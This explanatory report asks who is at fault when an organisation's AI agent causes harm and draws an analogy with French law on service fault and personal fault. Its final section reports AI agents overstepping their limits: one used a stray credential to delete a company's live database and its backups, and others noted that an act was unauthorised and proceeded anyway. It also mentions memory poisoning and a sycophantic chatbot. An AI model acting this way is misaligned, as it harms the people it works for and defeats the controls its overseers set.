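# Institutional fault and individual fault when an organisation's AI agent causes harm

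## AI agents at work and the question of whose fault an error is

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task by using tools such as a browser, a code shell or an account. Companies and public bodies now give agents work that employees used to do, and some of it goes wrong. The cause may be how the organisation works, a single choice somebody made when building or setting up the agent, or both.

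In a hypothetical case, a retailer has to refund a thousand customers who bought a faulty kettle. It gives the job to an AI agent, which searches the order database, draws up a list and asks an employee to approve the refunds. The employee approves them, and the agent pays a thousand people who bought a different kettle. The customers with the faulty one get nothing.

A manager who asks whose fault this was could hear three true answers. One is that the company's way of working let the error through, because customer-service staff had reported months earlier that the agent mixed up similar products, but nobody read the mailbox they used. An engineer could point to the line in the agent's instructions that told it to match orders by product name, although the two kettles share a name. The third answer is that the employee clicked "approve" after ten seconds.

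Data on how many organisations use AI agents lag behind the technology. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025, but the share using agents was in single digits in nearly every business function. That share has very likely grown since. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) describes companies using AI in more of their functions, with tools ranging from chatbots to systems that act on their own across whole workflows. The ONS, the UK's national statistics office, found that about 35% of UK firms with ten or more staff used some form of AI in June 2026, but its list of technologies has no separate entry for agents.

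Fault is harder to assign when an agent makes an error than when ordinary software does, because people give agents goals and leave much of the method open. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The request doesn't specify whether any website will do, how often the agent should report back, or whether it may pass work on to other agents. Likewise, in the kettle case, nobody wrote down which thousand people to pay. The agent produced that list, and an investigator has to trace it back to the human decisions that made it likely.

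### The parts of an agent

Agents have no standard architecture, as *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) points out, but most share the same parts. A language model does the reasoning. It reads and produces text, including text that requests an action. Standing instructions, which engineers call the system prompt, give the model its role and limits whenever the agent runs. Tools let the agent act on outside systems, for example by querying a database or making a payment. Many agents also keep a memory of earlier work. Ordinary program code, which Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) call scaffolding in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, connects these parts by assembling the model's input and passing its output to the tools. Permissions determine how the agent may use the tools, such as which accounts it may open, how much it may spend and which steps need a person's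 consent.

In the refund run, these parts would work together roughly like this. The scaffolding joins the employee's request to the standing instructions and passes both to the model. The model replies with a database query. The scaffolding runs the query and returns the results to the model, which uses them to draw up the list. Because the permissions require consent for payments, the scaffolding then shows the employee a summary and waits. Once the employee clicks to approve, the scaffolding sends the money.

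An error can enter at any of these steps. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a programming agent that leaves a bug in place because its scaffolding does not show it all the error messages. They also cite a real agent that had remote access to its user's computer and changed the system until the machine was unusable. Memory adds a further risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if an agent reads a poisoned attachment, acts on it and remembers it, the fault persists, which could not happen in a system without memory.

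### Who makes which choice

Four parties shape what an agent does. The developer is the company that trains the model or builds the agent product. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work. A supervising employee starts, watches or approves the agent's runs on the deployer's behalf. The user gives the agent a specific request.

| Party | What it usually decides | In the refund case |
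|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training; often the scaffolding, the built-in tools and the default settings | When two products share a name, the agent picks one and carries on instead of asking |
| Deployer | The task, the instructions for it, the accounts and tools, the spending limits, the steps that need approval | The agent matches orders by product name and may make a thousand payments in one run |
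| Supervising employee | Whether a given run goes ahead | The employee approves the list after ten seconds |
| User | The wording of the request | The request asks for refunds on "the faulty kettle" and gives no product number |

The roles overlap. In the refund run, the employee may have been both user and supervisor. In a shop's chat window, the user is the customer. A company that trains a model and runs agents on it is both developer and deployer, and a retailer that buys a model and trains it further on its own data takes over part of the developer's role.

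Other schemes divide the parties differently. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, names the model developer, the system deployer and the user as the three main parties. The deployer builds and operates the system around the model, so a firm that sells a finished agent product would be a deployer in that paper but is a developer in this report. The paper has no separate category for the supervising employee. Singapore's framework for agents, launched in January 2026, comes closer to having one. According to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), the framework lists operators beside developers, deployers and end users among those who need clear responsibilities.

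How much the deployer has to decide depends on what it buys. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* compares toolkits for building agents and says that the deployer must build any control its toolkit lacks. Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, for instance, comes with a permission model, but the deployer must add a lineage record, which shows where the agent's data came from. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 papers and open-source systems and finds that few of them let users edit or revoke a permission after granting it, although most commercial agents do. Without that option, a permission granted for one task can stay in force long after the task is over.

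Because many parties are involved, each can blame another. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user asking an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buying an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have done the shopping themselves, and the airline could have required a human buyer's consent. Each could have helped prevent the purchase, but that does not yet settle who was at fault.

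### Cause, blame, liability and the duty to explain

Assigning fault is difficult partly because the word covers several things that need separate answers. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's division of responsibility into causal responsibility, the duties of a role, legal liability and moral responsibility. For an agent's error, it helps to regroup these slightly into cause, blame, legal liability and the duty to explain and repair.

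Something can be a cause without being the only cause or the most important one. Porter and colleagues suggest a test that lawyers call NESS, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that are together sufficient for the outcome. In the kettle case, one set sufficient for the wrong payments contains the shared product name, the instruction to match by name, the permission to pay and the click of approval. If either the instruction or the click were missing, the rest would not produce those payments, so both are causes.

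The NESS test also handles cases in which it is misleading to ask the simpler question of whether the harm would have happened anyway. Suppose the bank details on file were scrambled too, so that even a correct list would have sent the money to strangers. If the company had corrected only one defect, the money would still have gone astray, so neither defect seems to have made a difference. NESS counts both as causes because each belongs to a set of conditions that is sufficient for the harm without the other. The unread mailbox is harder to classify, because whether it was a cause depends on what someone who read the reports would have done about them.

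According to Porter and colleagues, a person who causes harm deserves blame only if they could in practice have acted otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the result, and fell short of a duty or of the care that others may expect. If the approval screen showed only a total and a button, the employee was a cause of the wrong payments but had no way to foresee them.

Legal liability means that the law can make someone pay compensation or suffer a penalty. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a claim for negligence has to show that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty was meant to cover. An employer often has to pay for an employee's wrong even without breaching a duty of its own, and *What's my role?* (2024) notes that such vicarious responsibility does not require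 the party who bears it to have helped cause the harm. This is consistent with Porter and colleagues' inclusion of cause as a condition of liability, because the employee's wrong must still have caused the harm.

The duty to explain and repair can exist when nobody is to blame and no court is involved. It combines two of Hart's senses of responsibility: moral responsibility, which makes it reasonable to ask people for their reasons, and the duties of a role. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military teams of humans and AI, cites a declaration that frames role duties as a question, "Whose duty was it (or is it) to do something about this?" After the refund run, the retailer owes a thousand customers their money and an explanation of what happened, whatever it later concludes about the engineer or the employee.

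Confusing cause with blame creates practical problems. NHS England, which runs England's public health service, tells people who investigate patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because readers connect it with guilt and legal claims. Porter and colleagues, who report this advice, think the worry can go too far, since a cause is only the first condition for either. Their logic is sound, but staff who expect a finding of cause to lead to discipline will still be careful about what they tell an investigator. An inquiry therefore has to separate cause from blame correctly and also convince staff that the separation is real.

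### Institutional fault and design fault

The main candidates in a case like the retailer's are institutional faults and design faults. An institutional fault is a failure of an organisation's processes, such as review, escalation, staffing or response to warnings, whether or not any person did wrong. The unread mailbox is an example. A design fault is a specific, identifiable choice in an agent's training, instructions, tools or permissions that made the harm likely, such as the line about product names. A single incident can involve both.

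The pair is modelled on a distinction that French administrative law has drawn since 1873, between a fault of the public service and a personal fault of the official. French law has no category of design fault, so using it in place of personal fault is an analogy. The analogy rests only on the fact that a design fault, like an official's wrong, is one thing that an investigator can single out from the general running of the organisation, often with a date and an author. It does not imply guilt, since the engineer who wrote the line about product names may have done careful work at a time when no two kettles shared a name.

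Two chatbot incidents that Ezell and colleagues describe show what "identifiable" means in practice. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI traced this to a change in the system prompt, which an investigator can point to. A month earlier OpenAI had updated its model GPT-4o, which then became excessively flattering. OpenAI wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem in combination. No single choice stands out, so the case fits the definition of a design fault poorly. A more natural question is how the company tested the changes together.

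Either the developer or the deployer can be responsible for a design fault. Ezell and colleagues sort causes differently. They class training, system prompts and scaffolding as features of the system, and tasks, tools and information as features of the context. Under their scheme, giving an agent more access than its task needs is a problem of context. It is also a design fault in the sense used here if somebody chose to give the agent that access.

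The finding determines where investigators look and what changes afterwards. If the retailer blames the employee, it will retrain or replace them, and the next person will face the same screen. If it blames the line about product names, its engineers will search the record of changes, correct the line and check whether other agents contain a copy. That stops this error, but the next report from customer service will still go to a mailbox that nobody reads. Investigators examining the company's processes would ask who was supposed to read it and why nobody did. But staffing the mailbox would not correct the line, and the agent will keep paying the wrong people until someone corrects it.

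The finding also affects who has a reason to prevent the next error. Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one person, company or other legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, so that somebody has an incentive to take precautions. Which party is accountable matters because each controls different things. The retailer can rewrite an instruction or assign someone to the mailbox within a day. But if the error comes from how the model handles two products with the same name, the retailer can only work around it, and the developer would have to retrain the model.

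## Service fault and personal fault in French law

When a French official harms somebody, the victim may have a claim against the official, the public body that employs the official, or both, depending on how the courts classify the error. A service fault (*faute de service*) is a failure in how a public service works, and the public body is liable for it. A personal fault (*faute personnelle*) is a wrong so separable from the service that the official is personally liable for it. Judges developed most of these rules case by case, starting in 1873, when they were deciding only which court should hear a case and not yet who should pay.

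### The end of officials' immunity

France has two sets of courts. The ordinary courts hear disputes between private parties and try crimes. The administrative courts, headed by the Conseil d'État, hear disputes with public bodies. A law of 1790 bars ordinary judges from interfering in administration. When the two sets of courts disagree about which should hear a case, a separate court, the Tribunal des conflits, decides.

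Article 75 of the constitution of 1799 gave officials further protection for most of the nineteenth century. Nobody could take a government agent other than a minister to court over official acts without permission from the Conseil d'État. *France* (2017), a chapter in a comparative volume on the liability of public authorities, reports that the Conseil gave permission only once. The Conseil's own decisions suggest a milder practice, since claimants were free to proceed in nearly half of the cases. Still, the article became a symbol of arbitrary rule under Napoleon III, and the government that replaced his empire in September 1870 repealed it about two weeks later. For the next few years, the ordinary courts heard claims against officials of every kind.

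The Tribunal des conflits ended this with two decisions in 1873. In the earlier one, *Blanco*, workers at a state tobacco factory in Bordeaux had injured a child by clumsily pushing a wagon. The prefect, who represents the central government locally, wanted the claim against the State moved to the administrative courts. According to the decision's text, one of his reasons was that the rules on officials' liability varied from one branch of the public service to another. The judges split evenly, and the justice minister broke the tie in the prefect's favour. The Tribunal held, in a passage reproduced in Association Henri Capitant's *Une autonomie de sources* (2022), that the civil code's principles for private individuals could not govern the State's liability. Special rules applied, which varied with "the needs of the service" and had to reconcile the State's rights with private ones.

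*Pelletier*, decided in July of the same year, concerned claims against officials, not against the State as in *Blanco*. The general commanding the département of Oise under a state of siege had ordered the seizure of a newspaper that Pelletier was about to publish. Pelletier sued the general, the prefect and a police commissioner in an ordinary court, asking for his copies back and 2,000 francs. He no longer needed permission to sue them, because article 75 had been repealed.

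The Tribunal answered that there had always been two separate rules. The decree of 1870 had abolished the one requiring permission to sue an official, but the other still barred ordinary judges from ruling on administrative acts. Pelletier complained only of the seizure, which was such an act, and accused none of the three men of any personal wrong. The ordinary court therefore could not hear his claim, although it could have if he had alleged a personal wrong.

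The legal scholar Benoît Delaunay, in an article included in the readings in Université de Bordeaux's *La faute personnelle et la faute de service* (2019), thinks this went against the law because the judges used case law to bring back the immunity that the government had just abolished. The decree gives him some support, because it repealed article 75 along with every other provision meant to hinder proceedings against officials. But *Pelletier* did not fully restore the old system. An official who committed a personal wrong could now be sued in an ordinary court, and no authority could block the case by refusing permission.

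Boissard (2024), in an opinion first written for the *Papon* case of 2002, explains that the distinction still allocates cases between the courts and also determines who bears the cost of compensation. The public body bears it for a service fault, and the official for a personal fault.

### Fault without a culprit

One night in September 1906, a patient whom staff considered dangerous unscrewed the lock of his dormitory door with a coin at the asylum in Clermont, in Oise, and somehow got over the outer wall. Two nights later he set fire to two stacks of wheat and rye belonging to a farmer named Feutry. Feutry claimed 3,000 francs from the département, which ran the asylum, but did not accuse any particular guard.

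The details come from Teissier (2016), *L'extension de la théorie de la faute de service aux administrations départementales*, a reprint of the opinion that Georges Teissier gave the Tribunal des conflits in 1908 as its *commissaire du gouvernement*. Despite the title, the *commissaire* was a legal adviser to the court who proposed how it should decide. By then a civil court had awarded Feutry 2,370 francs, inferring from the escape that supervision was slack and the wall inadequate. Otherwise, it reasoned, the man could not have taken a lock apart unnoticed with so crude a tool, or got over the wall so easily.

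The appeal court in Amiens wanted to keep the case, reasoning that a département answers for its staff as a private employer does. Teissier argued that relations between a public body and its officials are not those of master and servant. He said they are governed by regulations and official orders that ordinary judges have no right to assess. The Tribunal des conflits sent the case to the administrative courts because Feutry was complaining about how a public service was organised and run, not about a wrong that could be separated from an official's job. It did not decide whether the département of Oise had to pay. *Feutry* matters because it accepted that a complaint about the service need not identify an individual at fault.

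*Responsabilité administrative et responsabilité des agents de l'administration*, a chapter of an administrative law textbook, calls this an anonymous service fault. Its example is a 1992 decision in which the Conseil d'État held a public hospital liable for a series of errors by several staff members. Inaction can also be a fault. The Conseil held the State liable to people who caught HIV from transfusions between November 1984, when officials received a report that heating blood products dealt with the risk, and October 1985, when the ministry acted on it.

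A fault may also be a service fault when the person who committed it is known. In 1934 an appeal court fined a soldier 25 francs for knocking down a cyclist and ordered him to pay the cyclist 7,000 francs as a first instalment of damages. The soldier had been driving in a military convoy at 20 kilometres an hour when the lorry in front slowed suddenly. He swerved, and his trailer hit the cyclist. *Faute personnelle et faute de service* (2024), a collection of cases for law students from the Centre juridique franco-allemand, includes the decision of the Tribunal des conflits in the case, *Thépaz* (1935). The Tribunal held that the soldier's fault, though criminal, was not personal because it was not separable from his duties, so the claim for compensation lay against the State.

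In French law, public employees can be convicted of a crime without having committed a personal fault that makes them liable for damages. In a psychiatric ward of a military hospital, a patient in an isolation room started a fire that killed five others. A criminal court gave the chief doctor and the safety officer suspended prison sentences for involuntary manslaughter, but found no such personal fault. In 2006, an administrative appeal court in Nantes held that the State should bear 75% of the loss and the patient 25%. The hospital had no fire instructions or drills for such patients and no central fire detection, and nobody had searched the patient, who still had a lighter.

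In English law, vicarious liability requires a wrong by an employee that is closely connected with the job. A farmer in Feutry's position would have to show either that someone on the staff was negligent, even if he could not say who, or that the asylum had breached a duty of its own. A claim based on the institution's own fault is an alternative route in England but the normal one in French administrative law. An English employee who commits a wrong at work remains liable to the victim alongside the employer, whereas a French official who commits only a service fault owes the victim nothing, because the public body takes the official's place.

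This leaves the question of how an organisation can be at fault at all. Édouard Laferrière, the jurist who did most to systematise French administrative law, wrote in 1887 that the law treats the public service itself as having committed the fault. The textbook chapter describes this as a fiction that treats the administration as a person and ignores the human conduct that must have caused the harm.

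The law professor Maurice Hauriou took the idea more literally. He cited a 1911 case from the commune of Leyme, where the mayor had refused two schoolteachers the keys to their lodgings for more than five months, mostly in winter. The teachers' family lived in a kind of shed, and the children became seriously ill. The Conseil d'État nevertheless held that the mayor had committed no personal fault, because the municipal council had backed him throughout and had even offered to resign with him. Hauriou concluded that beneath the legal entity there is a real group of people, who can share a passion and do wrong together. This is convincing for Leyme, where a group did decide, but it explains less about the asylum, where probably nobody decided that the wall should be easy to climb.

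### The kinds of personal fault

Laferrière also proposed the classic test for telling the two faults apart, in 1877, as adviser to the Tribunal des conflits in *Laumonnier-Carriol*. A harmful act remains administrative if it is impersonal and shows an administrator more or less prone to error, but is personal if it shows "the man with his weaknesses, his passions, his imprudences".

The phrase is still used, although it does not fit the later cases very well. It includes imprudence in personal fault, while the courts have come to treat most careless acts on duty, such as the soldier's swerve, as service faults. The faults they now count as personal fall roughly into three groups.

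- **Acts outside the service.** A firefighter started a fire while off duty. He made use of what he had learned in the job, but in 1991 the Conseil d'État held that the fault had no link with the service at all.
- **Acts within the service that serve a private interest or come from malice.** The mayor of Saint-Paul, on the island of Réunion, signed certificates stating that the commune owed a building firm 820,149 francs for roadworks. The firm had never done the work. A bank lent money on the strength of the certificates and could not recover it. The mayor had used the powers of his office, but he did so to enrich himself.
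- **Acts of exceptional gravity.** Over two years a primary-school teacher slapped and hit about fifteen pupils. School inspectors had praised his teaching and reported an atmosphere of trust in his classroom. The Conseil d'État held in 2008 that this did not make the violence less serious, and that the fault was personal although it took place in class.

The grounds for finding a personal fault overlap. In the Saint-Paul case, the judges cited both the gravity of the fraud and its motive. Intention is not enough on its own, as the Conseil held in 2015 in a case about another mayor. He had told a public meeting that it was almost a pity someone had called the fire brigade so early to a Roma camp. Lower judges had treated his remarks as a personal fault simply because he made them deliberately. The Conseil also found a personal fault, but because the remarks were incompatible with the duties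 of public office.

### Combined fault

Under the original scheme, a fault was either personal or of the service, and the victim had to guess which before choosing a court and a defendant. A wrong guess could delay the claim by years. Even a victim who correctly sued the official might find that the official had no money. Between 1911 and 1949, the Conseil d'État removed most of this risk in three steps.

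The case of Anguet came first. One evening in January 1908, he went to a Paris post office to cash a money order. *Détermination de la charge de la dette*, from the same textbook, explains that staff had locked the public door too early because the office clock was fast. An employee sent him out through the staff area, where two others were handling valuables. They thought he was walking past too slowly and shoved him into the street so hard that he broke his leg. A criminal court convicted the two men. Anguet also asked the minister responsible for the post for compensation. *Conseil d'Etat, 3 février 1911, Sieur X* (1911) shows that he heard nothing for more than four months, which legally counted as a refusal.

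The Conseil d'État ordered the State to compensate him, whatever the two employees might owe personally. The service was at fault for closing the door early, and the employees were at fault for using violence. Hauriou insisted that the State was paying only for its own fault, and that it had to cover the broken leg because the injury was one of the consequences of the early closing. On his reading, the State and its employees could both be liable only when there were two faults.

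That limit lasted seven years, until the Conseil d'État decided the Lemonnier case in 1918. At the annual fête of the commune of Roquecourbe, people were shooting at targets on a river, and a footpath ran along the far bank behind the targets. Walkers complained that bullets were passing close to them, but the mayor did not take the measures needed to protect them. A bullet then hit Mme Lemonnier. The ordinary courts awarded her and her husband damages against the mayor for personal fault. The Conseil d'État held that the couple could also claim against the commune, even though both claims concerned the same failure by the mayor.

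Léon Blum, later prime minister, was the court's adviser in *Lemonnier*. He argued that even if the fault could be detached from the service, the service could not be detached from the fault. The mayor had used his authority as mayor at a municipal event. The Lemonniers could not collect twice, however. The two sets of courts had to ensure that their combined awards did not exceed the loss, and the commune could take over the couple's claim against the mayor.

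In 1949, *Mimeur* extended the rule to officials who were not doing their jobs at the time. An army driver returning from a petrol delivery to Mâcon left the direct route to pass through the town where his family lived. He lost control of the lorry and knocked down part of the wall of Mlle Mimeur's building. The minister refused to pay because the detour was private. The Conseil d'État agreed that it was private but held the State liable, because the army had entrusted the lorry to the driver for a public service and the accident was therefore not "devoid of all link with the service".

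Since then, whether the public body must pay the victim has depended on that link. In later cases, the link did not depend only on whether the official was on duty or used official equipment.

| Decision | What happened | Did the public body have to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| *Sadoudi*, 1973 | An off-duty Paris police officer was handling his service pistol and accidentally killed a colleague in the room they shared | Yes. Police rules required him to keep the pistol at home, which created a danger for others |
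| *Pothier*, 1975 | A gendarme used his service pistol to kill one person and seriously wound another, out of revenge | No. The motive was private, and the shootings revealed no lack of supervision |
| *Raszewski*, 1988 | An off-duty gendarme murdered a hitchhiker with his own gun | Yes. He had been taking part in the investigations into his own earlier crimes, which helped him to stay free |
| Tribunal des conflits, 2009 | A French officer in Côte d'Ivoire wounded an acquaintance while explaining how to use a gun that he had helped him to obtain | No. He acted out of personal ties and without any instruction from his superiors |

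Judging by these cases, the courts consider whether the service helped create the danger. The service pistol counted in *Sadoudi* because the rules required the officer to keep it in the bedroom, but it did not count in *Pothier*. In *Raszewski* the gendarmerie supplied no weapon, but it did supply the inside knowledge that kept the murderer from being caught.

The Conseil d'État stated the modern rule in the Saint-Paul case in 2007. A victim who is not at fault can claim the whole loss from the public body if the official's conduct had some link with the service. This holds even if the service did nothing wrong and the official's personal fault caused the whole loss. The commune therefore had to pay the bank 574,104 francs. The French term *cumul* thus covers both two faults that jointly cause a loss, as in *Anguet*, and one fault for which two parties are liable, as in *Lemonnier*.

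### Recourse

Victims chose to sue the public body. Boissard points out that this risked leaving officials with no financial liability. Until 1951, a public body that had paid for an official's personal fault could not recover the money from the official. This applied even in a 1924 case in which an officer had ordered the shooting of a civilian.

On 28 July 1951 the Conseil d'État changed this in two decisions that work in opposite directions. In *Laruelle*, the State sought money from its employee. Laruelle, a non-commissioned officer, had taken an army car for a private trip in June 1945 and knocked down a woman. The State compensated her because the army had not properly controlled which cars left the garage, and then demanded 140,773 francs from Laruelle. He argued that he should pay less because the army was partly to blame. The Conseil rejected this and held that he had to repay everything.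 He had tricked the guard into letting the car out, so his own deceit had produced the service fault and he could not use that fault to reduce his debt.

In *Delville* the employee sought money from the State. Delville, a lorry driver for the ministry of reconstruction, had an accident in 1947 while he was drunk and his lorry's brakes were in bad condition. An ordinary court ordered him to compensate the victim for the whole loss, 170,771 francs. The Conseil d'État found that the drunkenness and the brakes had contributed equally, and made the State refund half. It refused to refund his legal costs because he had committed a personal fault.

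The same principle applies in both cases: the victim can recover everything from either party, and the administrative judge then divides the final cost according to how serious each party's fault was. The outcomes differ because the ministry had neglected its vehicle's brakes, and Delville played no part in that neglect. If several officials are at fault, each owes the public body only a share. The public body cannot collect the whole sum from whichever official can pay, although it could under ordinary civil law.

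*Papon* (2002) applied this to a graver case. Maurice Papon was secretary-general of the Gironde prefecture from 1942 to 1944. In 1998 a criminal court sentenced him to ten years in prison for complicity in crimes against humanity, for his part in the arrest and internment of Jews whom the occupiers then deported to Auschwitz. It also ordered him to pay the civil parties 4.72 million francs, about €720,000. Papon asked the State to cover the full amount, arguing that he had acted as an official.

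The Conseil d'État distinguished three cases. If a service fault is the only cause of the loss, the public body covers the official in full. If a personal fault is the only cause, the official gets nothing, however close the link with the service. If a personal fault and a separate service fault both contributed to the loss, the public body covers only the share caused by its own fault.

Papon argued that he had obeyed orders and acted under German pressure. The judges found that he had agreed to take direct charge of the prefecture's office for Jewish affairs, although his post did not require it. He had also acted before receiving instructions, in order to make the arrests fast and efficient, and had worked to make the convoys as large as possible, including by making sure that they took children placed with foster families. They held that these acts were inexcusable and exceptionally grave,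 and therefore a personal fault.

But the State had committed a fault that did not depend on him. French authorities had set up an internment camp at Mérignac, kept a card index of Jews and ordered the police to help with arrests, and the occupier had not directly forced them to do any of this. The interior minister denied that the State was liable. An ordinance of 1944 had declared the Vichy regime's anti-Jewish measures void, but the Conseil held that the ordinance could not relieve the State of liability for carrying them out, and that it instead implied that carrying them out could be a fault.

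The State had to bear half. The judges gave firm reasons for finding two faults, but they called the division a fair assessment and did not explain why the State's share was half. In *Delville* the court could at least say that the driver's drinking and the faulty brakes had contributed equally. In *Papon* the judges compared one man's zeal with a government's policy, and it is hard to see how that comparison could produce a figure.

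Recourse also protects officials. An official whom an ordinary court has ordered to pay for a mere service fault can recover the full sum from the public employer. If prosecutors bring charges over such a fault, the employer must help with the defence, usually by paying the legal costs.

### Why the doctrine has lasted

French writers most often justify this rule on the ground that the victim needs a defendant who can pay. In Marseille, a city manager forged payment certificates for work that a contractor had not done, and an ordinary court ordered him to pay a finance company €311,186. In 2013 the Conseil d'État held that the company could claim its loss from the city, whether or not the manager could pay. The victim gets paid first, and the city and its employee can then dispute who should bear the cost.

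Another reason for the distinction is that officials who fear for their savings may avoid decisions that the public needs. Françoise Roques, in a 1991 article in the Université de Bordeaux readings, writes that judges developed the distinction so that fear of liability would not paralyse public services. This is plausible, but the courts assume it without testing it. Roques also notes that recourse can bring the fear back, since officials who expect reprisals may become passive.

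Hauriou justified the State's liability more broadly, as a kind of mutual insurance against administrative accidents. Everybody benefits from asylums, police and roads, so everybody should share the losses these services cause instead of leaving them with the person harmed. This argument supports compensating the farmer Feutry but gives little reason for taxpayers to bear the final cost of the Saint-Paul mayor's fraud, so it has to be combined with recourse against the official at fault.

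Critics, including Delaunay, object that the doctrine of service fault hides the official who caused the harm. Delaunay adds that the rules protect officials more than victims. Defenders can answer that compensation is only one form of accountability. A service fault does not prevent disciplinary action or prosecution, as the case of the two hospital officers shows, and a public body can recover the compensation it paid from the official if the fault was personal.

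Public bodies decide for themselves whether to seek recourse against their staff, and according to Roques they have seldom done so. Hauriou doubted that such claims would achieve much. In 1957 the court's adviser Kahn warned that they would fall mainly on people low in the hierarchy, because it is easier to separate a subordinate's fault from the job. He expected claims against corporals and trumpeters who had once done badly what their superiors did every day with unfailing luck. Individuals can still be liable under the doctrine, but whether anyone pursues them depends largely on the employer, which may have reasons to keep quiet or to single somebody out.

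The other main objection is that nobody can say exactly where the boundary lies. Édouard Dubout, in a 2009 article in the same readings, complains that the courts use gravity to define several categories at once. In some activities a public body is liable only for a gross fault (*faute lourde*), a serious kind of service fault, so the fault must be grave enough to count as gross but not so grave that it becomes personal. The courts have also disagreed on how much gravity matters. In 2008 the criminal chamber of the Cour de cassation, the highest ordinary court, held that a deliberate and inexcusable breach of professional duty could be a personal fault because of its gravity. In 2010 it held that no fault committed on duty with the means of the service was separable, however grave. By 2016 it had largely returned to its earlier position.

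The same crime can be a personal fault for one participant and a service fault for another. In 1999 the prefect of Corsica had gendarmes secretly burn down beach restaurants that stood illegally on public land. The courts convicted both the prefect and the colonel who carried out the order. For damages, though, they found a personal fault in the prefect, who had acted on his own initiative, and only a service fault in the colonel, who had acted under orders and without personal interest.

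Dubout would keep the categories but drop some of the subdivisions. He thinks judges use the categories to balance the interests of victims against those of the administration, and that some vagueness follows from that purpose. According to the textbook chapter, the meaning of personal fault also depends on the type of dispute. The Conseil d'État reads it narrowly when a victim seeks compensation. It reads it more broadly when an official asks the employer to pay for a defence, because the employer has no reason to fund one for somebody who has seriously breached professional ethics.

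The uncertainty also harms victims less than it did in 1873. Boissard explains that the courts developed combined fault partly because it is hard to tell in advance which kind of fault an official has committed. A victim can now sue the public body without knowing which kind it was, provided there is some link with the service. For the official, the kind of fault still determines whether the employer pays for a defence and who bears the final cost of the damages.

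## Whether the AI agent itself can be at fault

An AI agent that takes over an official's work leaves a gap in the French scheme, which provides only for officials and public bodies. One way to fill it would be to put the agent in the official's place and ask whether it committed a personal fault. There is a short argument against doing so:

1. A personal fault needs a bearer whom a victim can sue, an employer can discipline and a court can order to pay.
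2. An AI agent cannot be that bearer, because it owns nothing and has no legal standing.
3. If an error in the work of a service is not somebody's personal fault, it is a fault of the service.
4. An agent's error is therefore a fault of the service.

### Testard's version of the argument

In *L'administration numérique* (2021), the law professor Christophe Testard applied similar reasoning to French public bodies, in response to the fear that they would escape responsibility as machines replaced their staff. He argues that the individual wrongdoer is central in civil and criminal law but matters less in administrative law, where the fault belongs to the service from the outset, and that a machine replacing the individual matters no more than the individual did. He therefore expects automation to strengthen service fault and narrow personal fault further.

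Testard also denies that machines are fully autonomous. He argues that a program results from choices people made at the start or while it was running, and that the official who uses it remains responsible because the tool only helps the official to decide. His description of tools as aids no longer fits well, because an agent that pays a thousand refunds does more than advise, and an employee who approves the list after ten seconds decides very little. But his point about earlier choices still holds, since somebody gave the agent permission to pay.

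Even if an agent cannot commit a personal fault itself, the harm it causes is not always a fault of the service, because a person may have acted through it. For example, a clerk who tells the agent to send the refunds to his own account commits a personal fault and merely uses the agent to do it.

It also assumes that every harmful error is somebody's fault. Testard points out that French judges mostly require public bodies to take proper care, not to guarantee a result, taking into account the body's resources and how foreseeable the harm was. A public body could test an agent thoroughly, restrict its permissions and watch its runs, and the agent could still make an error that nobody had reason to expect. An agent's error is therefore a reason to look for a service fault, but it does not prove one. The victim might get nothing under a rule based on fault. French courts do sometimes compensate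 people without any fault, for instance after an explosion at a munitions store. Testard considers whether a large store of hackable data is a similar danger, but he doubts it because security measures reduce the risk.

Testard himself worries that when public bodies buy design and programming from outside, it becomes harder to tell who is responsible, and the public bodies may find it easier to shift liability to a supplier. He also worries that officials may use an algorithm to disguise a political choice they do not want to defend. He thinks liability law can prevent this. It can make the public body pay, but critics of service fault, such as Delaunay, would object that the official who made the choice stays hidden.

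### Agents that break their instructions

An agent that does what its instructions forbid looks more like an official who has committed a personal fault. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes a case from late April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent from Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate system for testing changes, when it ran into a problem with a credential. It found a token, which works like a password, for PocketOS's cloud provider in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete the storage volume that held the live database, which also erased the backups. The deletion took about nine seconds, and the cloud platform required no confirmation. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent afterwards listed the ones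 it had broken.

Some agents have written in their reasoning that an act was unauthorised and then gone ahead with it. OpenAI agents did this in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If an employee did the same, a French judge would at least consider whether it was a personal fault.

One reply is that disobedience alone is not personal fault. The mayor of Saint-Paul committed a personal fault because he used his office to enrich himself. The PocketOS agent had nothing to gain and deleted the volume while trying to fix a problem that was blocking its task. But the Conseil d'État has also found personal fault without private gain, as with the teacher who hit his pupils, and destroying a company's database is serious.

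The comparison with the teacher depends on what the agent can be said to have known. The list of broken rules is weak evidence of this because the agent wrote it after the deletion. A model can produce such a list by comparing the rules with a record of events, even if the rules played no part in what it did earlier. Reasoning written before the act is better evidence because it shows at least that the model was processing the prohibition when it went ahead.

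If a judge did find a personal fault in the agent, very little would change. A French victim can claim the whole loss from the public body if the wrong had some link with the service. An agent's wrong would have that link, because the agent works only on the organisation's tasks, with the organisation's tools and accounts. The victim would therefore still sue the organisation. The finding would matter only when the organisation tried to recover what it had paid, and the organisation would have nobody to claim from.

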